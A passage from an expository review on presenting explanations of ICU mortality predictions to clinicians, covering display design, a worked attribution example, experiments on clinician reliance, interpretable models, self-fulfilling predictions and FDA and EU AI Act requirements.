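Nurses and doctors want different amounts of detail. In Pittsburgh, nurses preferred simple, fixed displays of information they could act on or use to justify calling a doctor, while doctors preferred displays they could explore. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split among four doctors and four nurses in Dresden, who saw a mock-up of a system that recommends ventilator settings. Both groups liked its first screen, which showed the system's certainty and a warning about unusual inputs. For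 the second screen, the doctors chose a list of every input with its value and time of measurement, while the nurses chose a list showing only whether each input was available. The nurses also doubted that nursing staff would use a chart of the most important variables.

The difference between doctors and nurses may be partly due to familiarity, because the doctors had helped to develop the system and the nurses had never seen it. Still, Jung and colleagues sensibly conclude that nurses will probably not open the second screen, so no necessary information should appear only there.

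Clinicians disagree about heat maps too. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, a 2026 study by Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues, compared three displays that explain an adult patient's risk of needing a breathing tube within the next hour. According to a summary of the study, *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, 206 clinicians recruited online answered questions about all three.

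| Display | Preferred by | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map that combines measured values with their contributions | 55% | 76% |
| Force plot, in which contributions push the risk up or down | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart of importance over time | 15% | 90% |

The Dresden doctors, by contrast, thought a heat map useful for research but unsuitable for daily work. Their version showed how important seven variables had been to successive recommendations, but not the variables' measured values. The intubation version included the values and covered ten variables over six hours, or about 60 cells. Neither result is much evidence for a map with 1,536 cells. Clinicians also preferred the display they understood least, although the survey had only seven comprehension questions for all three formats, so a single badly worded question could account for much of the gap in comprehension.

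Bar charts of Shapley values have a similarly mixed record. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten infectious disease and emergency specialists in Pavia to rate three explanations of whether a patient with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. The infectious disease specialists preferred the Shapley chart in 72% of cases. The emergency specialists preferred it in 44% and a decision tree in 36%, perhaps because the tree resembles the flowcharts they already use. In Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff also favoured the Shapley chart, and thought short if-then rules were too superficial.

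However, *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies and reports that staff had trouble reading Shapley plots or values in four of the five studies that described using them. Both findings can be true, because a chart can be the easiest of three to read and still be hard. A plot with a dot for every patient is also much harder to read than a few bars for one patient.

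Staff disagree most sharply about advice. In eight of the 16 studies, they wanted explanations they could act on, including recommended next steps, but the Bristol doctor did not want the computer to recommend anything. The heart staff liked counterfactual explanations, which describe how the inputs would have to differ for the prediction to change. Haas and colleagues rightly caution against basing treatment on them without careful limits. "With a lactate of 1.5 the risk would be 20%" describes how the model responds to a different number, but a tired doctor may read it as the benefit of lowering lactate. A mortality model can safely prompt only actions that do not depend on cause and effect, such as examining the patient or repeating an old test.

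Clinicians also seem less worried than researchers about explanations that disagree. Rahman and colleagues showed participants two patients and, for each, the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, only one method's list included the vital sign that had triggered the alert. This disagreement is a fault by the Toronto team's consistency criterion, but most participants were untroubled as long as the alert was accurate, and three remarked that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Their view is reasonable if an explanation is only a reason to go and check the patient. However, both alerts in the exercise were correct, and at the bedside nobody knows yet whether an alert is correct.

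### From 1,536 numbers to a short statement

An invented patient was admitted to the unit at 08:00 on Monday, and it is now 08:00 on Wednesday. Five GRUs, trained from different random starts on the usual 32 inputs, put the patient's risk of dying before leaving hospital at 27%, 31%, 35%, 38% and 44%. The average of their logits is −0.63, which is a risk of 35%. The reference input, a record with average values throughout, has a logit of −2.20, or 10%. The cells of the attribution map, averaged over the five networks, must therefore sum to the difference between these logits, +1.57.

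The first step is to add up the cells. The researchers chose the groups beforehand, partly by organ system, as the Bristol staff suggested.

| Group | Inputs | Attribution (logit) | Rank by size in the five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tests (urea nitrogen, creatinine) | 2 | +0.62 | 1 to 2 |
| Lactate | 1 | +0.45 | 1 to 3 |
| Blood pressure | 3 | +0.38 | 2 to 4 |
| Age, sex, ethnicity, first admission | 4 | +0.30 | 3 to 4 |
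| Breathing rate and oxygen saturation | 2 | −0.24 | 5 |
| All other inputs | 20 | +0.06 | |
| Total | 32 | +1.57 | |

The second step is to decide whether the reasons are reliable enough to display. Here every named group has the same sign and roughly the same rank in all five networks. If kidney tests ranked first in one network and last in another, the display should give the risk and add that the reasons differ between versions of the model. When the researchers replace the lactate row with the average and rerun the networks, the predicted risk falls to 26%, so the networks rely on lactate. The display omits this figure because staff could mistake it for the effect of treatment.

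The next step is to choose the drivers for each screen. The first screen lists kidney tests, lactate and blood pressure as reasons for a higher risk, and breathing as a reason for a lower one. Age and its attribution of +0.30 go on the second screen, where ethnicity has its own line so that anyone checking the model for fairness can find it. The first screen leaves out attribution values because the Dresden doctors thought that exact values on such a chart mattered less than the differences between the bars, and most readers can't interpret a logit of +0.45. The order of the list is enough.

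To explain the rise from 18% at Tuesday's 08:00 round, the researchers compute a second map with Hardt and colleagues' reference, the patient's own record carried forward from the round. The logit has risen by 0.89 since then. Lactate accounts for +0.41, kidney tests for +0.36, blood pressure for +0.12 and breathing for −0.09, while the other new results cancel out. The remaining +0.09 comes from the networks' memory, which kept changing without any new result. The display needs a separate line for the change because lactate contributed most to the rise, while kidney tests contribute most to the current level.

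The fifth step is to give the time of each value. Staff measured lactate twice, at 16:00 on Monday (2.1 mmol/L) and at 13:00 on Tuesday (4.0). Forward filling copied the second result into every later hour, and those 19 cells together received +0.42 of lactate's +0.45. That result is now 19 hours old. Telling staff its age gives them a reason to repeat the test.

Finally, someone has to compare the model's inputs with the chart. This patient has received norepinephrine since 14:00 on Tuesday and has been on a ventilator since 18:00. Neither treatment is an input to the networks, so they underestimate the risk associated with the patient's blood pressure and breathing values. Barda and colleagues left treatments off their final display because they assumed the electronic record would show them nearby. It is safer to print the few treatments that change how a listed driver should be read. They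 need their own heading so that staff don't mistake them for model inputs. In one study that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, doctors saw vital signs on the screen and wrongly assumed that they had gone into a score based only on the chest X-ray.

### The same patient, shown well and badly

The left-hand version follows from the steps above, and its "was" refers to the value known at Tuesday's round. The right-hand version uses the same networks and map.

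| | Usable display | Bad display |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Risk of death in hospital: 35%. Five versions of the model: 27% to 44%. Average patient: 10%. | Mortality: 34.78%. HIGH RISK |
| Change | Up from 18% at yesterday's 08:00 round, mainly with new lactate and kidney results. | |
| Raising the estimate | Kidneys: urea nitrogen 52 mg/dL (was 31), creatinine 2.4 mg/dL (was 1.5), 06:00 today. Lactate: 4.0 mmol/L (was 2.1), 13:00 yesterday, 19 hours old. Mean blood pressure: 66 mmHg (was 78), hourly. | Kidneys 39.5%, lactate 28.7%, blood pressure 24.2%, age 19.1% |
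| Lowering the estimate | Oxygen saturation 97% (was 91%), breathing rate 16 (was 26), hourly. | |
| Not in the model | Norepinephrine since 14:00 yesterday. Ventilator since 18:00 yesterday. Consciousness, notes, how the patient looks. | |
| Advice | | Reduce lactate to lower risk |

The bad display gives the risk to two decimal places, although the five networks' estimates differ by 17 percentage points. Clinicians in the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed took decimals as a sign of accuracy and found them hard to relate to a decision.

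The display's percentages for the drivers are shares of the +1.57 logits, but a reader could easily take "lactate 28.7%" to mean that lactate accounts for 28.7 points of the 34.78% risk. The four shares also add up to 111.5%, because the display leaves out the −15.3% for breathing and the 3.8% for all other inputs. Without the breathing line, staff cannot notice that the model has counted the ventilator's work as recovery.

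The bad display doesn't show that the lactate result is from the day before, or that a drug is holding up the blood pressure. Its advice is the worst part, because it presents an attribution as the effect of a treatment.

The usable display also has weaknesses. It is about 100 words long and takes roughly 25 seconds to read. In a think-aloud study by Bergomi and colleagues, two clinicians each spent an average of 17 seconds on a Shapley chart. A nurse may want only the first two lines and the age of the lactate measurement. The range from 27% to 44% covers only the differences between training runs, so it would not widen if all five networks made the same mistake about patients on norepinephrine. The 10% is the prediction for a record of average values, which may differ from the unit's actual death rate, so the second screen should give both.

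That second screen can show the table of groups and graphs of the measured values. It can also include an optional hourly map of the eight variables behind the listed drivers, with filled cells in a paler colour.

### What asking people cannot settle

Many clinicians would probably prefer the bad display at first sight because it is short and confident and ends with an action to take. Asking people which explanation they like rewards these qualities, but the intubation survey suggests that people may not prefer the explanation they understand best.

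Twelve of the 14 Australian clinicians said that they trust a tool more when it agrees with their thinking. Revising a display until clinicians approve therefore carries the same risk as choosing an explanation method because its explanations seem plausible. In Pavia, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although the researchers had chosen cases in which half the predictions were wrong.

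The samples are small and probably unrepresentative. Most of the Toronto clinicians already knew about machine learning, the Dresden doctors worked on the project they were judging, and the Bristol interviews included nobody with a consultant's responsibility for the final decision. Clinicians' preferences also vary a good deal. Bergomi and colleagues had two clinicians rate the explanations of each case, and no pair reached even moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.4) for any method. Ten people can show that a chart is confusing, but with this much variation they are too few to establish which of two reasonable charts is better.

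Interviews are also poor at uncovering needs that people don't know they have. A clinician who has never heard of forward filling will not ask which lactate values are copies, although the Dresden doctors came close to asking when they chose the list with time stamps. Interview answers also may not predict behaviour on a ward. Jung and colleagues cite evidence from intensive care that what clinicians say about an explanation may not match how they use it.

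Before installing a display, a hospital can inexpensively test whether staff understand it. Staff would see one of the two displays for 20 seconds and then answer questions with known answers, such as how old the lactate result is, whether the model uses the norepinephrine data, and whether lowering lactate would reduce the risk. The third question matters most because the correct answer is that this can't be determined from the display.

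## Judging whether explanations are fit for clinical use

Staff who understand an explanation can still make worse decisions with it than without it. Researchers test for this by giving clinicians patient cases, varying whether an explanation accompanies the computer's advice, and comparing the decisions. Few of these experiments involve mortality predictions, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks, mainly diagnosis and the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

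### What explanations do to decisions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. In this randomised study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

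According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so an attentive clinician had a chance to catch the error.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps (points) | Change in accuracy with heat maps (points) |
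|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The changes are measured against the 73.0% accuracy that clinicians reached alone. Heat maps reduced the loss from the biased models by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2), so they may have offset part of the loss but are very unlikely to have offset all of it. If these estimates are right, a tool with heat maps would raise average accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of its predictions were biased, compared with a fifth for a tool without them. Even then, accuracy could fall for patients over 80 if they received all the biased predictions.

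An X-ray heat map shows where a model found evidence but not how the model interpreted it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) used something closer to an attribution map, a list of the variables that mattered most to the advice. Each of 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressors for 16 patients with sepsis. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, the recommendation of a program called the AI Clinician, or that recommendation with the explanation.

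The recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted them by 85 ml an hour. Both shifted vasopressor doses by the same amount. Doctors who rated the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, so a hospital can't learn from a satisfaction survey whether explanations affect prescribing. The experiment also can't show whether a larger shift would have been better, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

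Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour among 24 intensive care clinicians who thought aloud while treating four patients with sepsis. The clinicians rated advice with a chart of Shapley values 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale than advice in plain text. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whichever format they saw, compared with 33% without advice. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, so growing familiarity may explain part of the higher ratings.

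Half of these clinicians used the advice only in part. They might give the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or wait two hours to see how the patient responded. A study that records only agreement misses such partial use.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 228 US critical care physicians each received one of three forms of advice on difficult cases. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case to set a standard for a good decision.

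| Advice | Share of decisions that were optimal |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice. Always following the single recommendation would have led to a good choice only 31.8% of the time, and physicians who saw it did much better than that. When it was poor, they often chose a slightly different dose. The researchers had expected lists of options to protect independent judgement, but these did no better than a single recommendation, and some physicians found conflicting options confusing. None of the formats was an attribution map, but the result is a reason to doubt that extra information alone will improve decisions.

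Written cases also don't reproduce bedside conditions. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a chart and a researcher who played the nurse. A screen showed dosing advice with four kinds of explanation. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 doctors, who made 37% more fixations on unsafe advice than on safe advice but paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

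These doctors apparently recognised the unsafe doses from their own knowledge. But those doses were extreme, and a predicted risk of 35% that should be 55% would be much harder to spot.

Experiments suggest that explanations have a small and unreliable benefit. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. When AI helps clinicians, most of the improvement often comes from the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% once a heat map was added. The last gain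 was not statistically significant.

### Trust is different from appropriate reliance

Developers often justify explanations by saying they increase trust, and clinicians tend to agree. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 79% of the acute-care staff surveyed said that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust. But Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found only ten studies that had measured the effect. Trust rose in five and did not change in three, and in two it rose or fell depending on how clear and coherent the explanation was. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one involved only two physicians.

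Increasing clinicians' trust in a model is not an improvement in itself. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised dermatologists' trust scores by 17.5%. But the dermatologists trusted the model about equally when its confidence was high (average score 6.95) and when it was low (6.96).

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Researchers can measure it by recording a clinician's answer before and after the advice and calculating two rates:

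$$\text{acceptance of correct advice} = \frac{\text{wrong answers changed to the correct advice}}{\text{wrong answers followed by correct advice}}$$

$$\text{resistance to wrong advice} = \frac{\text{correct answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{correct answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

A clinician who always follows the computer scores 100% on acceptance and 0% on resistance, and one who ignores it scores the reverse.

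Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied these measures to 46 dermatology physicians, who answered questions alone and could then revise their answers after seeing those of a language model with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and both rates were about 64%. The rates changed sharply, however, depending on whether the physician thought that at least one source supported the model's answer:

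| Physician's view of the sources | Accepted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 76.9% | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supports the answer | 34.0% | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians therefore made both their best and their worst changes of mind when they found the supporting sources convincing. The table does not prove that the sources caused these changes, because physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. Still, attribution maps that look plausible but are unfaithful to the model carry the same danger.

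*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reports a study in which clinicians given explanations did better overall at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

These rates don't transfer directly to mortality, because one patient's outcome can't show whether a predicted risk of 35% was right. Researchers could instead ask clinicians to estimate the risk before and after seeing the network's estimate, and score each answer by its squared distance from the outcome, with 1 for death and 0 for survival. Suppose a doctor estimates 20%, sees the network's 60% and moves to 40%. If the patient dies, the doctor's error falls from 0.64 to 0.36, and if the patient survives, it rises from 0.04 to 0.16. Over several hundred patients, the average change in error shows whether moving towards the network's estimates made the clinicians more accurate.

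The sample should include patients for whom the network's predictions are known to be misleading, such as those on norepinephrine, which isn't among its inputs. A useful explanation would make doctors follow the network less for these patients and more for the others. Another group of doctors could see scrambled explanations as a control, like the decoy maps in a plausibility test. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a control, in which the researchers shuffled the pairs of variables and contributions without telling the clinicians.

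### No trial has counted deaths

No published trial appears to have assigned intensive care patients or units to mortality predictions with and without explanations and compared patient outcomes. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. The evidence for explained mortality models is usually much weaker. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* (2025), for example, illustrates clinical use with Shapley values for two past patients. Newer experiments still tend to use written cases. One listed by UCSF gives clinicians predictions that are deliberately misleading, but its main measure is diagnostic accuracy.

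The size of the trial is one obstacle. If 11% of patients die in hospital and the prediction lowers this to 10%, a trial needs about 14,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two such groups would take more than four years of admissions to the intensive care units in MIMIC-IV. Measuring the explanation's effect would require a third group whose clinicians see the prediction alone, and the difference between the two prediction groups would probably be smaller.

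Predictions can't help patients unless staff act on them. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of 362 live sepsis alerts in which 30% of nurses and 9% of doctors and other prescribers said an alert had changed the patient's care. A smaller trial could measure how soon staff examined the patient, how many extra tests they ordered, and how often and how early they limited treatment.

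### The dispute over whether explanation is necessary

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither agreement nor a trend towards it. Proponents argue that clinicians answer for their decisions, so they need reasons that they can check and give to families. On their view, an opaque prediction offers no reasons, so clinicians can't tell when it is wrong for a particular patient unless they also have an explanation of it. They conclude that nobody can use an opaque prediction responsibly without an explanation.

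Critics accept that clinicians are responsible but deny that responsibility requires knowing how a tool works. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding its mechanism. Defenders of explanation reply that a doctor at least knows what went into the decision to prescribe, and that evidence about drugs transfers between hospitals more reliably than evidence about models. For example, one program for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists in development but could not grade many images taken in poorly lit rooms in a Thai hospital.

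Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the model's training data, which a clinician can compare with the local patients if the developers publish a description of the data. Their argument is stronger. If a hospital begins to test lactate in every patient, a network trained on data from selective testing may make wrong predictions while its attribution maps still look normal.

The claim that clinicians cannot detect errors without reasons is partly true, since a bare "35%" gives them little to question. But some of the most useful information on a display is not an attribution. For example, staff can discount the prediction if they know that the lactate result is 19 hours old or that the network receives no data on vasopressors. None of the experiments described here measured the value of such facts separately from that of the attributions.

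Whether explanations are fit for clinical use depends largely on whether they expose errors, which has to be tested in experiments. Clinicians who saw heat maps of biased models still did much worse than clinicians working alone, and the doctors in the simulated ward gave the explanations no extra attention when the advice was unsafe. The doctors studied by Nagendran and colleagues changed their doses just as much without an explanation as with one. This conflicts with another common premise, stated in *Explainable Machine Learning for Prediction of Future High-Severity States* (2026), that physicians are less likely to rely on predictions that nobody can explain adequately.

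Better explanations than the crude ones in these experiments might work, but until someone demonstrates that, the possibility can't justify a general rule against unexplained predictions.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make the main opposing argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Current methods only approximate what a model does and offer no dependable check on a single case. Readers assume that the model used a highlighted feature as a doctor would, so a plausible explanation may reassure them about a wrong prediction. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should rely on thorough validation across different settings, and that explanations are more useful to developers looking for faults. Abgrall and colleagues add a checklist for clinicians, which covers the model's purpose, the patients it suits, the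 source of its data, its known weaknesses and how the hospital monitors it.

There is fairly good evidence that explanations can falsely reassure clinicians. Besides Chanda and colleagues' results, three studies in Jackson and colleagues' review found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The faithfulness tests also support the claim that attribution methods are approximate.

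Validation doesn't settle the question as fully as this side suggests, because an average can hide failures. Sivaraman and colleagues evaluated their sepsis model on 6,928 patients before the 2026 experiment, and overall its recommendations scored better than the original clinicians' decisions. For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, that advantage disappeared. A hospital that knew only the overall score would have trusted the model too much for these patients, with whom it most needed help.

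Validation on similar patients can also fail to reveal that a model predicts well for a bad reason. Abgrall and colleagues describe a mortality model, trained on MIMIC-III, in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. Researchers found this by examining the model, which supports using explanations during development and review. It is much weaker support for showing attribution maps to nurses during patient care.

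In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust based on following a model's reasoning from trust based on its track record. Psychologists at a Danish online clinic valued explanations that resembled their own reasoning but also asked for continuing evaluation data. Clinicians may reasonably want both kinds of evidence, but for a mortality network the track record should come first, because an explanation can't make up for poor calibration. A well-calibrated network with known limits could be useful even without an explanation.

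### Using a model that staff can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the choice between an opaque model and an approximate explanation of it. In a 2019 article, Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions developers should build a model whose calculation people can follow, because its explanation is then exact. They often assume that this costs accuracy. Harutyunyan and colleagues' 2019 benchmark allows a comparison for death in hospital:

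| Model | AUROC | What a reader would have to follow |
|---|---|---|
| SAPS II, an established severity score | 0.777 | a short table of points |
| Logistic regression | 0.848 | 714 weights |
| Standard LSTM | 0.855 | no direct reading possible |
| Best recurrent network in the study | 0.870 | no direct reading possible |

Logistic regression's AUROC was 0.007 below that of the standard LSTM and 0.022 below that of the best network, which means the best network ranked about two more pairs of patients correctly in every hundred. SAPS II did much worse, but it uses data from only the first of the benchmark's two days.

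The logistic regression is harder to interpret than one might expect. Its 714 inputs are summaries of the benchmark's 17 variables, such as the average heart rate over the first tenth of the stay and over the whole stay. Many of these summaries overlap, so one heart rate summary may have a positive weight and another a negative one. Each input's contribution can be calculated exactly, but a doctor would still need someone to group the contributions.

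Models that add up one curve per variable are a promising compromise between accuracy and readability. In the pneumonia study that described the asthma rule, such a model, with terms added for some pairs of variables, reached an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest. Those patients were not in intensive care. Kumar and colleagues' organ-score network also lost no accuracy in intensive care, but only its final step is readable.

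The evidence therefore favours trying a readable model first. Developers who choose a GRU instead should report how much better it performs than logistic regression and an additive model on the same patients. A gain of 0.02 could justify the extra difficulty if it comes from patients whose care might change, but not if it comes from reordering patients who are all at low risk.

A readable model's weights would show the effect of treatment no better than the GRU's attributions do. The model would also share the problem that arises in predicting mortality but not in most diagnoses.

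### When a prediction helps to cause a death

Unlike a prediction of pneumonia, a prediction of death can contribute to the outcome it predicts. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop or withhold life support, and a high predicted risk may influence that decision. If the patient then dies, the prediction appears to have been correct.

Suppose a network predicts an 80% risk of death for each of 100 patients, although only 50 of them would die with full treatment. Staff and families see the prediction and limit treatment for 60 of these patients, all of whom die. Of the other 40, 20 die. The network predicts a 10% risk for each of another 100 patients, and 10 of them die whether or not anyone sees the prediction.

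| | Full treatment for everyone | Treatment limited for 60 high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among patients with a predicted risk of 80% | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Deaths among patients with a predicted risk of 10% | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The network was badly calibrated until staff acted on its predictions. Its calibration now looks perfect and its AUROC has risen, because 30 people died who would otherwise have survived. The example is extreme, since doctors rarely base such a decision on one number, but a weaker influence would shift both measures in the same direction. If the hospital then retrains the network on its new records, the training data will include the error.

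*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that some models can harm patients yet still rank them well by risk after deployment. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, so it is useless for decisions. Good calibration in live use is therefore not enough to show that a mortality model is safe.

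The loop can start in the training data, before anyone installs the network. MIMIC includes patients who died after staff limited their treatment, and a network trained on those deaths learns to predict death for similar patients. An attribution map would highlight their abnormal kidney tests, lactate and blood pressure. The map could be faithful and plausible and still give a family the impression that physiology alone had produced the 80% prediction.

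This case is a problem for every position in the dispute. Monitoring can show excellent performance while the harm continues, and a readable model can have the same error in its weights. An explanation may reveal a crude sign of earlier decisions, such as a priest's visit or a resuscitation order in the notes, but it can't show which deaths illness made inevitable and which followed a limit on treatment.

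Hospitals can still reduce the risk by first running the network silently, storing its predictions where staff can't see them, and checking its calibration against patients' outcomes. This prevents the network from influencing care during the test, but doesn't remove the effect of earlier treatment habits in the training data. Once staff can see the predictions, the hospital should record when they limit treatment and whether they had seen the predicted risk, and compare survival with that in similar units that don't use the network. Until that comparison has been made, staff should not use the prediction as a reason to limit treatment.

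### What the law requires

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information about patients or similar material, support the recommendations of health professionals, and not analyse medical images or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment. Health professionals must also be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

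The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its interpretation of these conditions in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The main relaxation is that the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A GRU that reads 48 hours of vital signs would probably not qualify for the exemption. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA counted repeated measurements from a monitor as a pattern, and it was concerned that people making urgent decisions have too little time to review the basis of the advice. An attribution map would not remove either obstacle. For the review condition, the agency recommended mostly documentation, including a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, along with relevant facts about the patient,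 including missing data.

In the European Union, software that informs treatment decisions generally counts as a medical device. The AI Act classes its AI as high-risk if an outside body must assess the software, as is usual. Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Bergomi and colleagues take the Act to require that clinical AI explain its reasoning to users. Abgrall and colleagues read it as requiring documentation and information but no particular explanation method. The text fits the second reading better, because it sets no level of explainability and names no technique. Article 14 also requires human oversight, and the people overseeing the system must be able to recognise a tendency to rely on it too much.

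Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only those involving systems on a separate list in the Act. The list includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general, so it would usually exclude a mortality display on a ward. The EU's data protection law requires hospitals to inform patients about fully automated decisions, and lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. That requirement does not apply when a doctor weighs a prediction with other evidence, because the decision is not fully automated.

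As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to the systems it lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Hospitals and developers should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text, not from the 2024 version or summaries of it.
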